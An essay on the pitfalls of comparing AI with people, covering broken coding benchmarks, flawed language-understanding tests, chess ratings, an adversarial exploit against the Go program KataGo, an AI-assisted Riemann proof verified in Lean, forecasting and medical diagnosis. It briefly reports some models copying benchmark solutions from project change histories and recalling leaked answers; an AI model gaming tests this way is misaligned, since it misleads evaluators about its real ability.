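A test can give the wrong result even when nobody cheats. SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard test of AI programming, has 500 problems taken from real open-source software. The model is given a description of a fault and the unrepaired code, and has to write a fix that passes tests it cannot see.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) audited 138 of the benchmark's problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct fix doesn't need, and in 18.8% they checked for features missing from the problem description. One set of tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the description, so a programmer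 who solved the problem but called the function something else would fail.

The 59.4% comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. If nobody could pass those without inside knowledge, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, and the best model was already at 80.9%. The same problems would have made a human baseline misleading, unless the people tested had written the original fixes.

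Models have some inside knowledge because the problems and their solutions are on the public internet, where developers collect training data. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, it recalled the release notes for a later version of the software, which named the parameter that the tests required. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given only a problem's ID number, reproduced details of the description and the fix word for word. The final percentage doesn't show how much strict tests lowered a model's score or how much leaked answers raised it.

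OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too, estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation. An automated review with human supervision found faults in 27.4% of the tasks, and a separate review by engineers found faults in 34.1%.

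Models must have passed some of the broken tasks, because they scored 80.3%, and the highest possible score would have been about 73% if every broken task were impossible to pass. Some tests are too loose to catch incomplete fixes, and the engineers picked this as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' own change histories.

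### Older claims about language understanding

Claims made between about 2018 and 2023 that AI had surpassed people at understanding English rested on tests with similar faults. Simone Tedeschi and colleagues examined them in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* and found that the human scores on SuperGLUE came from small samples and unevenly paid workers. At the time, the best systems beat the human baseline on six of SuperGLUE's ten tasks.

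Some of the answer keys were wrong. One passage explains that shower gel is a good substitute for shampoo, but when the question asks whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel, the official answer is "true". Another question asks what affects the motion of an object, and the key counts "mass of the object" as correct but "the object's mass" as wrong. A careful reader loses marks on questions like these. A system trained on similar material may pick up patterns that match the key, so the errors do not necessarily lower human and AI scores equally.

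Systems also found shortcuts in valid questions. Natural language inference tests whether a system can tell if one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. The workers who wrote the examples often created contradictions by adding a negative word, and programs learned to do surprisingly well from the second sentence alone. Google's BERT got near-human scores with the help of such cues, then fell to chance level or below when researchers wrote examples in which the cues suggested the wrong answer. Overlap between training and test material had an even larger effect on another benchmark, WebQuestions. A model called BART correctly answered 76% of the questions it had seen in training, but less than 2% of those where neither the question nor the answer had appeared in its training data.

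The human scores were not comparable even with one another. Most were based on a majority vote, but one was an average of individual scores. On SQuAD1.1, a reading test, the "human" was a single worker whose answer had to match what other workers had marked, which probably made people look worse than they were. Another task was to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The annotators were not professional dictionary writers and didn't have the list of meanings used for the answer key, but they still scored 80%, compared with 77.7% for the best system.

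Tedeschi and colleagues also want a system to explain its answers before anyone calls it superhuman. This is reasonable if the claim is about understanding, because an explanation can reveal that the system relied on a shortcut. It's too strict for a claim about accuracy alone, because a program that labels new, unrelated sentences more accurately than people do is better at labelling them, whether or not it can explain how.

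### What a fair comparison can and cannot equalise

A tester who wants to compare an AI with people can give both sides:

- the same questions, new to both, with an answer key that independent experts have checked
- the same instructions, information and tools, and a memory that lasts for the whole task
- the same number of attempts, and the same way of combining them
- the same rules about shortcuts, stated in advance
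- a proper chance to do well, which for people means training and decent pay, to match the effort that developers put into tuning a model

A fair time limit is hard to set. Equal hours favour the AI on short tasks, since it reads and types faster, and a limit on the number of actions favours whichever side can think longer between actions. Results at several time limits, as in RE-Bench, are more informative than results at any single "fair" limit.

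Testers can't remove every difference between a model and a person. The model may have trained on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, while the person has spent decades handling physical objects. A person can also play a game for the first time only once, whereas testers can restart a model from the same state and give it as many first attempts as they like.

People can also run a thousand copies of an AI model at once. If a job consists of a thousand separate one-hour problems, the copies can finish it in the time one copy takes to solve a single problem. To do the same with human workers, an employer would have to find a thousand qualified people. METR doesn't count such a job as a thousand-hour task, because it is a one-hour task done a thousand times. Copies help much less with work like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals the next problem.

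Running more copies of a model doesn't help if they all fail in the same way. METR tested GPT-5 repeatedly on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A thousand copies would almost certainly produce a correct answer to most of the tasks with mixed results, although someone would still have to pick it out. They would probably still fail many of the tasks that GPT-5 never solved.

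## Games, mathematics and forecasting, where results need no human judge

Much of the trouble with the tests described so far came from marking errors, such as mistakes in answer keys and hidden tests that rejected correct programs. Some tasks avoid this because the result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Checkmate ends a chess game, a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof, and next month's inflation figure will show whose forecast was closer.

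Manheim's *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* uses chess to show why judging by results matters more as machines improve. In 1970, grandmasters could have graded a program's moves, and for decades their grades would have ranked the programs correctly. By the late 1990s the method would have stopped working, because the moves grandmasters like aren't always the ones that win. Games between programs avoid this problem because no human has to judge who won. Manheim thinks people will probably notice superhuman mathematics too, because a machine will rigorously prove things that humans cannot.

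### What a chess rating predicts

Chess organisations rate players by a system that the physicist Arpad Elo devised. The gap between two ratings predicts how the players will score against each other, with 1 point for a win and ½ for a draw:

> expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

If A's rating is 400 points above B's, the exponent is −1 and the formula gives 1/1.1, or 91%. B can then expect about nine points from 100 games.

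Magnus Carlsen reached the highest chess rating any person has held, 2,882, in 2014. Stockfish is rated roughly 3,650 on lists for chess programs. The 768-point gap gives Stockfish an expected score of 98.8%, so Carlsen at his peak could have expected two or three draws in 100 games.

The two ratings come from different pools, so they may not be directly comparable. Programs get their ratings from games against other programs, and hardly anyone now arranges serious matches between a leading program and a grandmaster. But the verdict would hold even if Stockfish's rating were 300 points too high, because its expected score would still be 94%.

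Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov in 1997 showed a much smaller lead. It won the match by 3½ to 2½, or 58% of the points, which is what the rating formula predicts for a lead of about 58 points, and six games are too few to establish even that. Manheim estimates that programs became far better than the best grandmasters about a decade later. Throughout that decade it was true that a machine had beaten the world champion, but the claim at first referred to one close match and later to a contest that no human could expect to win.

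### A superhuman Go program with a blind spot

An Elo rating sums up a player's strength in one number. This works as long as a player who beats B usually also beats the players B beats. Researchers found a program for the board game Go whose results depart sharply from this pattern.

KataGo is a free program that plays Go far better than human professionals. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat it. The attacking program improved by playing KataGo repeatedly, and it could use KataGo's own network to predict its replies. It eventually won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, which by the Elo formula would make it about 600 points stronger. Yet human amateurs easily beat the attacker, even though they would lose badly to KataGo in an ordinary game.

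The attack exploits the rule that Go players capture stones by surrounding them. The attacker lets KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then slowly surrounds the ring itself. A competent person would see the danger, but KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it, perhaps because such rings seldom came up in the games it played against itself during training.

People can use the same trick. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked with the researchers, learned it and beat KataGo in 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play. He relied on a program that had already searched for and found the weakness, but preparing for a particular opponent is normal in competitive games. A human champion would probably have studied the trick after losing to it twice.

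Defences have helped only partly. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three: the KataGo developers' training on hand-made examples of the dangerous positions, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a Go program the researchers built on a different kind of neural network. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers still beat the three programs in 91%, 81% and 78% of games, mostly with variations on the same ring.

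KataGo is therefore superhuman at Go against opponents who play normally, which covers nearly every game people will play against it. The claim fails if the conditions (C) allow the opponent to study the program first. A chess or Go rating measures only average strength, which is a poor guide to how a program will play in the worst position a determined opponent can find.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

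The most famous mathematical result obtained with AI concerns prime numbers, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7, which divide only by 1 and themselves. Primes get rarer as numbers grow, making up 25% of the numbers up to 100 but only 7.8% of those up to a million. A formula estimates how many primes lie below any given number, and the true count is sometimes higher and sometimes lower. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann put forward in 1859, implies that the true count stays as close to the estimate as possible.

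Riemann tied the size of these errors to the zeros of what is now called the zeta function, meaning the inputs for which its output is zero. Some zeros lie at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all the others lie on one vertical line in the plane of complex numbers, where the first part of each number, its real part, is exactly ½. According to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, computers had already confirmed this for trillions of zeros, but no amount of checking could have proved it because there are infinitely many.

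In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, an American foundation, offered $1 million each for solutions to seven problems, including this one. At the time, the mathematician Alain Connes called them "totally inaccessible to computers", according to Mint's *AI’s mathematics blitz pushes science into strange new territory*.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a four-page note on his website. In it he announced that he had proved the hypothesis with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and linked to 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. He did not publish a version of the proof for people to read.

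Earlier, in August, an unreleased version of Claude had failed to settle the hypothesis but, according to Anthropic, produced a weaker result as a by-product. Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that the model raised a lower bound in a closely related question about the zeros from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic did not expect those techniques to lead to a full proof. On 6 October, OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians saw as a stepping stone. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, Jonathan Keating of Oxford said that he had never expected to see even that in his lifetime, and that the November result was "several orders of magnitude more shocking".

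The argument starts from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics that mirrors the whole numbers. His method used a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers themselves. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge found a substitute, a long chain of mathematical transformations, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has since laid out the core of the argument in 15 steps. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* highlights one central idea from his analysis, building objects that are highly divisible but also limited in size. These two properties conflict. In the simplest case, a whole number that is divisible by a million and smaller than a million can only be zero.

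### What the Lean check established

Someone who writes a proof in Lean has to spell out every step. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. If one step out of millions fails, the kernel rejects the proof. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified on 21 November that both the statement and the proof were correct. Mathlib is the main shared library of mathematics in Lean, and the contributors to Lean and Mathlib are the people best placed to judge.

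The statement needs checking because Lean can confirm only that a proof establishes the claim at the top of the file. An author could write something easier there and give it a famous name. Alpöge's code proves a definition that was already in Mathlib, and which Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described the year before. In words, it is:

> For every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0 and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is ½.

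This is the hypothesis as mathematicians state it. The number 1 needs an exception because the zeta function is undefined there, but Lean assigns it a value. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code matches the definition exactly.

That leaves the possibility of a fault in Lean. In September, the security firm Trail of Bits published *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), which describes a bug that made Lean accept a very short, invalid proof of a theorem that took mathematicians more than three centuries to prove. The bug affected stable versions up to 4.33.1. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports compiling all 175,187 of Alpöge's files without errors in version 4.33.1, which has the bug.

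So approval by one copy of Lean would not have been enough. The reviewers exported the proof as plain data, so that no hidden code in the files could interfere, and ran it through several separately written checkers. Nanoda, which is written in a different programming language, took 28 minutes, and con-leche took just over three. Con-leche comes with a formal proof, assuming standard set theory, that it can never accept a false proof. An older version of con-leche gave no result because it couldn't handle one type of definition in the code, but none of the checkers rejected the proof. The proof could be wrong only if all the checkers shared a fault or had different faults that happened to let the same error through.

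A proof checker can test a language model's work without circularity because, as Hindustan Times points out, the two kinds of program have little in common. A language model works by statistics and makes mistakes, whereas a proof checker applies fixed rules literally. The result of the check is the same whether a person, a model or a random number generator wrote the proof.

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released two shorter versions, again written with Claude. According to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), one has about 300,000 lines and is meant to be readable, while the other has about 76,000. Rubinstein checked the 76,000-line version the next day and found no errors. The code also proves a broader statement about related functions called Dirichlet L-functions. The joint certification covers only the original hypothesis, but both statements passed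 Sutherland's checks.

Outsiders have checked the AI results less thoroughly on another of the seven prize problems, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for how fluids move. In September, OpenAI claimed that an internal model had solved it in 88 hours. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that OpenAI had written its results out fully in Lean. Even so, when the Riemann proof appeared two months later, mathematicians thought the Navier–Stokes proof looked correct but had yet to vet it fully, according to an agency report in The Standard's *Anthropic researcher says Claude solved math's greatest riddle*. On 20 November, the same day as the Riemann proof, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result. Nobody outside the team had checked it when Hindustan Times covered it.

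### Who found the proof, and who understands it

The certification doesn't show how much of the work Claude did. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that the collaboration lasted about six weeks. Alpöge chose the approach and steered Claude towards it, but he wrote that near the end Claude "far outpaced me". International Business Times UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that he credits Claude with suggesting that the length of the chain be set to the square root of a quantity X in the argument. He also admitted that he had a limited grasp of some of the mathematics, and warned that his account of Claude's parts might make no sense.

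Few people could have guided Claude as well. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* describes a man with a Princeton doctorate and a prize for America's top young mathematician, who said after leaving Harvard that his dream was to solve this problem. Steven Strogatz of Cornell compared him and Claude to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. Brian Conrey, a specialist on the hypothesis, told the AFP news agency that he didn't think any human had been about to find the proof. Both views can be true, and neither settles what would have happened if someone less skilled had guided Claude. Testing that would require giving the same version of Claude to several number theorists and also running it with no guidance at all, which nobody has reported doing.

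Human understanding of the proof is further behind. The note mentioned a written draft of more than 250,000 pages, and newspapers repeated the figure, but Alpöge said three days later that it had been a joke. The second version of Rubinstein's account ran to 265 pages and still lacked readable proofs of several steps. Two other expositions, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, follow the argument step by step. AI did much of the work on both, and by 1 December no independent mathematician had reviewed either in full. The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* quotes Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, as saying that mathematicians had "learned almost nothing" from the proof. That may well change as people read the shorter versions. Sutherland told Eisenstadt and Metz, in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis*, that mathematicians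 have years of work ahead on the proof.

The Clay prize is also undecided. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported in December that no journal had published a complete human-readable account of the proof. Martin Bridson, the Clay institute's president, said the rules dated from "a pre-AI era". In The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, he says conversations about the prize are continuing. The delay isn't evidence against the proof, since the institute would make any author wait.

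Within hours of Alpöge's claim, Ravi Vakil, a mathematician at Stanford, announced that Alessandro Masullo had a proof made entirely without AI. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* describes it as a 900-page draft that Masullo had shown to other mathematicians months earlier. He had worked on it for almost 12 years, according to a news report in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, and he said it wasn't fit to submit. Brian Conrad of Stanford found it credible and without major gaps, but he is Masullo's former thesis adviser and so isn't a neutral judge. TechRadar's *Claude may have cracked a $1 million math problem* reports that several people have since used AI to find possible problems in the argument. If Masullo can repair them, a person will have reached the same result independently by a completely different route.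 So far, only Alpöge's proof has passed a check that doesn't rely on human readers.

### Why the failures have to be counted

Hindustan Times counts hundreds of long-standing open problems that people have solved with AI since September 2026. That is remarkable, but we can't calculate a success rate without the number of attempts, and failed attempts don't make news.

Epoch AI ran a test that counted failures as well as successes. It gave AI a fixed budget to attempt 68 open problems associated with the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, and the AI solved two, or 3%. A newspaper could truthfully have reported that AI had solved two problems no mathematician had solved, without mentioning the other 66. If 3% were typical, 300 solved problems would imply about 10,000 attempts. The true rate surely varies with the model, the budget and the problems, so this only illustrates how much a list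 of successes can leave out. The Riemann hypothesis had at least one failed attempt behind it, the one in August.

AI does much better on the same organisation's exam-style questions. FrontierMath, the benchmark behind the 2025 MIT contest, has a section of especially hard problems called Tier 4. The best score on it was about 5% when it launched in July 2025. By September 2026, as the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. The mathematicians who wrote these problems know the answers. A system can therefore be nearly perfect on the hardest questions that mathematicians can write and mark, while AI still fails most of the time on questions that nobody has answered.

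### Whether "no human had done it" is a stronger test

In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician and writer Kit Yates (2026) thinks people will look back on November 2026 as when they realised AI "had overtaken humans" in arguably the hardest mental work there is. Others went further and debated whether superintelligence was close. It seems natural to treat an unsolved problem as the highest possible bar, since a system that solves it has done what no human had.

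Generations of the best mathematicians tried and failed to prove this hypothesis, so the comparison group is as strong as it could be. We can't assume the same of every open problem, because some have received very little attention.

A list of open problems leaves out every problem that people have already solved, so the human score on it is always zero. Suppose that mathematicians have solved 90 problems out of 100, and that an AI which has never seen the solutions has a 50% chance of solving any given problem. It will solve about 45 of the 90 and about five of the other ten. The claim "AI solves five problems that no mathematician has solved" would be true, but the mathematicians would still be ahead by 90 to 50. ARC-AGI-2 has the opposite bias, because it includes only puzzles that people had solved.

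A mathematician with the same budget as the AI might well have solved none of the 68 Erdős problems, so Epoch AI's 3% result doesn't show that the AI is worse than human experts. To compare them, someone would have to give human experts the same problems and the same limits.

Proving something new is therefore stronger evidence of a system's best performance than beating a baseline is, but weaker evidence of how often the system succeeds or how it would compare under equal conditions. The Riemann proof supports the claim that an unreleased version of Claude, directed by an expert, proved a theorem no one else had proved. It doesn't show that Claude alone is better at research than mathematicians, though it makes that a good deal more plausible than it was in October.

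Another Anthropic project can be compared with a human baseline. Fermat's Last Theorem already had a human proof, and Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had led an effort to translate it into Lean since 2024, with a five-year grant. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that dozens of Claude agents finished a translation of 13 million lines in 11 days. The task and the human competitors were known in advance, and the agents were much faster. Buzzard compiled the code himself, and commented that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result. He has a point, since nobody doubted the theorem, but speed at a known task is the evidence needed to claim that AI surpasses people at formalisation.

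Eugenia Cheng, a mathematician quoted in The Week, rejects the comparison. She likens the Riemann proof to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest, a feat of engineering that has nothing to do with mountaineering. She objects to the choice of task, T. If the task is to find out whether the hypothesis is true, the proof succeeded. If it is to give people new ways of thinking, which is why many mathematicians valued the problem, then a proof that nobody yet understands has done little of that so far, and Lean can't measure how well a proof does it.

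### Forecasts and the Brier score

The Riemann proof surprised forecasters. Some had expected the problem to remain unsolved until 2035, and in October Tao had suggested that people and AI together might solve it by 2050. But one surprise doesn't show that those were bad forecasts, because events given a 10% chance should still happen about one time in ten. Judging a forecaster takes many outcomes, even when no human judge is needed to settle each one.

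Forecasts are usually judged by the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who gives rain an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it rains. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% to every question gives 0.25.

In 2026 an AI system won a Metaculus Cup, one of a series of forecasting tournaments on current events run by the website Metaculus. Progress had been quick. In 2025 a system from the British start-up Mantic had attracted attention by coming eighth in the summer cup. These tournaments are much better evidence of forecasting ability than tests on past events, because the questions concern the future, so no model can have found the answers in its training data, and the human entrants choose to take part and often have years of practice.

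The format suits a machine. Metaculus compares each forecast with the other entrants' forecasts on the same question and adds up the results, so entrants benefit from answering every question and revising whenever news arrives. A program can do this every day, while most people don't have the time. That is an advantage for a client who wants constant coverage, but it makes the win weaker evidence about judgement on any single question. Beating the individual entrants also doesn't show that the program can beat their combined forecast, which tends to be more accurate than most of them.

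Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in earlier contests, are harder to beat. The Forecasting Research Institute compares them with language models on the ForecastBench benchmark. In its October 2025 results, superforecasters did better than the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101, adjusted for the difficulty of the questions. For scale, a forecaster who is always 91% sure, and right 91% of the time, scores 0.082, and one for whom both figures are 89% scores 0.098.

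Detecting gaps this small takes many questions. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if it comes true and 0.81 if it doesn't. In a contest of 50 questions, one extra miss therefore raises the average score by 0.016, which is most of the gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters. First place in one tournament can depend a good deal on luck, so a series of high placings would be stronger evidence.

The superforecasters' lead on ForecastBench dates from October 2025, so it is also weak evidence that they still lead. When the institute published the result, models were on course to match superforecasters in about November 2026, by a simple extrapolation of the trend, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. The cup win suggests that the gap has narrowed or closed. Showing that AI has passed the superforecasters would require both to answer the same new questions, with the same deadlines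 and chances to update, until there were enough results to distinguish a score of 0.08 from one of 0.10.

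## Translation, diagnosis and persuasion, where people are the measure

Unlike a chess result, a translation needs someone to judge it, and often a diagnosis does too. Testers either use people's answers as the answer key or ask people to rate the system's output, as expert graders do with office work. A system marked against a human answer key can lose points for being right when the key is wrong, as in the labelling tasks mentioned at the start. Raters give high scores to whatever they like, which may be a confident but false sentence.

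Some of the coding and language tests described earlier had careless mistakes in their answer keys that rechecking could correct. The mistakes discussed here are harder to correct, because there may be no better authority than the people who made them.

### A perfect program that scores 90%

Suppose radiologists label 1,000 chest X-rays as showing pneumonia or not, and get 100 of them wrong. If their labels are used as the answer key, a program that is always right will score 90%, while one that has learned every one of their mistakes from the same radiologists' labels will score 100%.

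A program can score above 90% on this test only by repeating some of the key's mistakes. A program that scores 93% matches the key on 930 of the 1,000 scans, but the key is right on only 900, so at least 30 of the matches are shared mistakes. The program is right on 97% of the scans if it shares exactly 30 of the key's mistakes, but on only 83% if it shares all 100. We can't tell from the score alone whether the program is better or worse than the people who wrote the key.

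If several people label each item, the method in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* can use their labels to calculate an upper limit on the average person's accuracy and a lower limit on the program's.

The ceiling comes from how often people agree with each other. Two radiologists who are both right must give the same answer. If each is right on 90% of scans and their errors are independent, both are right on 81%, so they agree on at least 81%. The argument also works backwards. Radiologists who agree on only 81% of scans can't be right on more than 90% on average:

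> average person's accuracy ≤ √(average agreement between two people)

The floor is the program's score against the combined human answers, such as a majority vote:

> program's accuracy ≥ program's agreement with the combined answers

If a program's minimum accuracy is higher than the average person's maximum accuracy, the program beats the average person. For example, if radiologists agree on 81% of scans, their average accuracy is at most 90%, so a program that scores 93% would beat the average radiologist by at least three points.

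Each bound depends on an assumption. The ceiling assumes that when one person gets an item right, the others are at least as likely as usual to get it right too. This is normally true because some items are easy for everyone, but it could fail if each person specialised in the cases that the others find hard. The ceiling still holds when people make the same mistakes, because shared mistakes increase agreement, which raises the ceiling and makes it harder for the program to exceed.

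The floor rests on the assumption that where the combined answer is wrong, the program is more likely to give the true answer than to repeat the mistake. In the X-ray example, the program would then repeat at most 50 of the key's 100 mistakes, which narrows the range from 83–97% to 93–97%.

The researchers tested both assumptions on tasks with known answers. Ten online workers looked at computer-generated images of 20 to 40 objects and picked the most common colour or shape. The workers were right 84% of the time about colours and 54% about shapes. They were slightly more likely to be right when another worker was also right, as the first assumption requires. When the workers' combined answer about shapes was wrong, a weak program was right 58% of the time and a stronger one nearly 90%.

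I find the second assumption much less safe for language tasks. The programs in this test learned to detect objects and then counted them, so they had little chance to pick up the workers' habits. A language model typically learns a labelling task from the same sort of people who write the answer key, and may learn their mistakes too. The paper recommends checking the assumptions against a small set of true answers where possible, but no such set exists for many language tasks.

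If the assumptions hold, the evidence that models outperform the average annotator is strong for natural language inference and weak for classifying film reviews. On an inference test with 10,000 sentence pairs, agreement among the five annotators implied that the average annotator would score at most 87.9%. A model called SemBERT scored 91.9%, and the method gave over 99.9% confidence that it was better. In telling praise from criticism in film reviews, StructBERT scored 97.1%, above the average annotator's ceiling of 93.9%, but there were only 1,821 reviews and the confidence was at most 62%. When the task was to sort reviews into five grades instead of two, none of the models listed reached the ceiling.

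The human baseline throughout is one annotator picked at random. A majority vote of the same annotators could still beat the program.

### The 2018 claim of parity in translation

A sentence can have many good translations, so testers usually ask people to rate the output instead of matching it to an answer key. Using such ratings, Hassan, Aue and colleagues at Microsoft reported in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018) that their system translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators did, and significantly better than crowd-sourced amateurs.

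Parity meant that bilingual crowd workers, scoring one sentence at a time, gave the machine's and the professionals' translations scores that did not differ significantly. A less sensitive test makes this kind of parity easier to reach, and almost any system would have passed if the workers had scored at random.

In *Attaining the Unattainable?*, Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018) re-examined the claim with three changes. They separated news originally written in Chinese from text translated into Chinese, compared professional translators with non-experts as judges, and let the judges see the surrounding sentences. On the originally Chinese text, the machine had not reached parity. Translated text is probably easier for a machine to turn into English because it tends to be simpler and may keep some of the structure of its original language.

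The professional translators also agreed with each other more than the non-experts did, and were better at telling human from machine translations. We'd expect this if the crowd workers had missed a real difference in quality. The machine translations fell short even though the human translations had important faults.

The surrounding sentences matter because Chinese often leaves out the subject. A machine translating only "resigned on Tuesday" has to guess whether to write "he", "she" or "they". Any of these makes a good English sentence, so a rater who sees nothing else has no reason to object. Someone reading the whole article will notice that "he" is wrong if the previous paragraph says the minister is a woman.

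*Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018) had professional translators rank whole documents, using the same human and machine translations that Microsoft's team had found equal. Its premise was that human translation was still better, but that raters would notice only if the test made it possible. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) supported this premise, finding that professional translators significantly preferred the human translations while non-experts did not. It therefore attributed Microsoft's finding to weak evaluation design.

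The retests overturned the claim for the 2018 system, but they can't settle whether machines have reached parity by 2026. Today's language models can read a whole article before translating any of it, which removes one handicap the retests exposed. I expect the gap is much smaller now, and perhaps gone for news in widely spoken languages. Showing this would take the same kind of retest, with professional translators comparing whole articles without knowing which came from the machine. Non-expert ratings would be even less useful than in 2018, because current models write so fluently that readers may not be able to spot a mistranslation from the English alone.

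### Doctors and diagnostic AI on written cases

Diagnosis is easier to score when a later test or operation reveals what the patient had. The strongest recent comparison of AI with doctors, published in *Science* in October 2026, used cases of this kind. It tested Microsoft's MAI-DxO, a harness in which several AI agents imitate a panel of doctors. The agents question a simulated patient, order tests and discuss possible diagnoses.

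| Cases | MAI-DxO | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| 304 case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83.2% | 36.1% |
| 325 emergency-department encounters | 80.3% | 46.8% |

These figures come from International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026). The journal's case reports include the final diagnosis, so the correct answers didn't come from the doctors in the study. The differences of 47 and 34 points are also far too large to be explained by chance in which cases were selected.

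The comparison group is the study's weak point. According to UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*, the doctors were general practitioners and internists (doctors who specialise in general adult medicine), each working alone. Specialists or teams usually handle cases this complex, and the study included neither. The International Business Times headline ends with "Than Real Doctors". Revell's (2026) headline, *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, is better because it gives both the comparison group and the task.

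Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, called the result a step towards "medical superintelligence". It may be, but Genewein and colleagues' definition requires a machine to beat large groups of experts, and this one has beaten individual generalists.

The conditions under which the doctors are tested also matter. In an earlier version of the *Science* study, from 2025, they had no references, tools or colleagues to consult, and TechRepublic's *Microsoft's Medical AI Redefines Diagnostics* gives their accuracy as 19.9%. In the *Science* version they could use textbooks and online sources, as Qubit's *Sokkal pontosabban diagnosztizál bonyolult eseteket a Microsoft AI-rendszere, mint a háziorvosok* (2026) reports, and their score nearly doubled. Access to references probably explains part of the increase, though the doctors and the mix of cases may have changed as well. The AI looked four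 times as accurate as the doctors in the earlier version and a little over twice as accurate in the later one.

Most of the machine's ability came from the underlying language model. OpenAI's GPT-5, with only a short prompt, got 78.9% of the journal cases right. The MAI-DxO harness raised this by about four points and cut the estimated cost per case by about $3,000, from $8,400. The harness helped weaker models more, raising Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from 46.4% to nearly 69%. In the emergency cases, UA.News reports that the harness did not significantly improve accuracy or cost.

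The journal's cases are also rarer and more complex than those a doctor ordinarily sees, which is partly why journals publish them. A system that tends to suspect unusual illnesses could do well on them but needlessly alarm patients with colds. Some of the cases may also have been in the models' training data. The emergency cases are closer to ordinary practice, and the AI's lead on them was smaller but still large.

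### From medical records to patients

*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), a preprint by other researchers, used the records of real emergency patients, selected at random from a major teaching hospital in Boston. It compared the model's second opinions with those of board-certified physicians at three points: when the patient arrived, when a doctor first examined them, and when they were admitted to the hospital or intensive care. The study appeared in *Science* in April 2026.

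The OpenAI model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, against 55% for physicians, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). Human Progress, quoting *Science*'s news report, puts the physicians' range at roughly 50% to 55% and says these figures are for early emergency cases. The model had only the electronic records and the information available to doctors at the time. In Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026), Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, took the result as proof that the technology works with messy real-world data.

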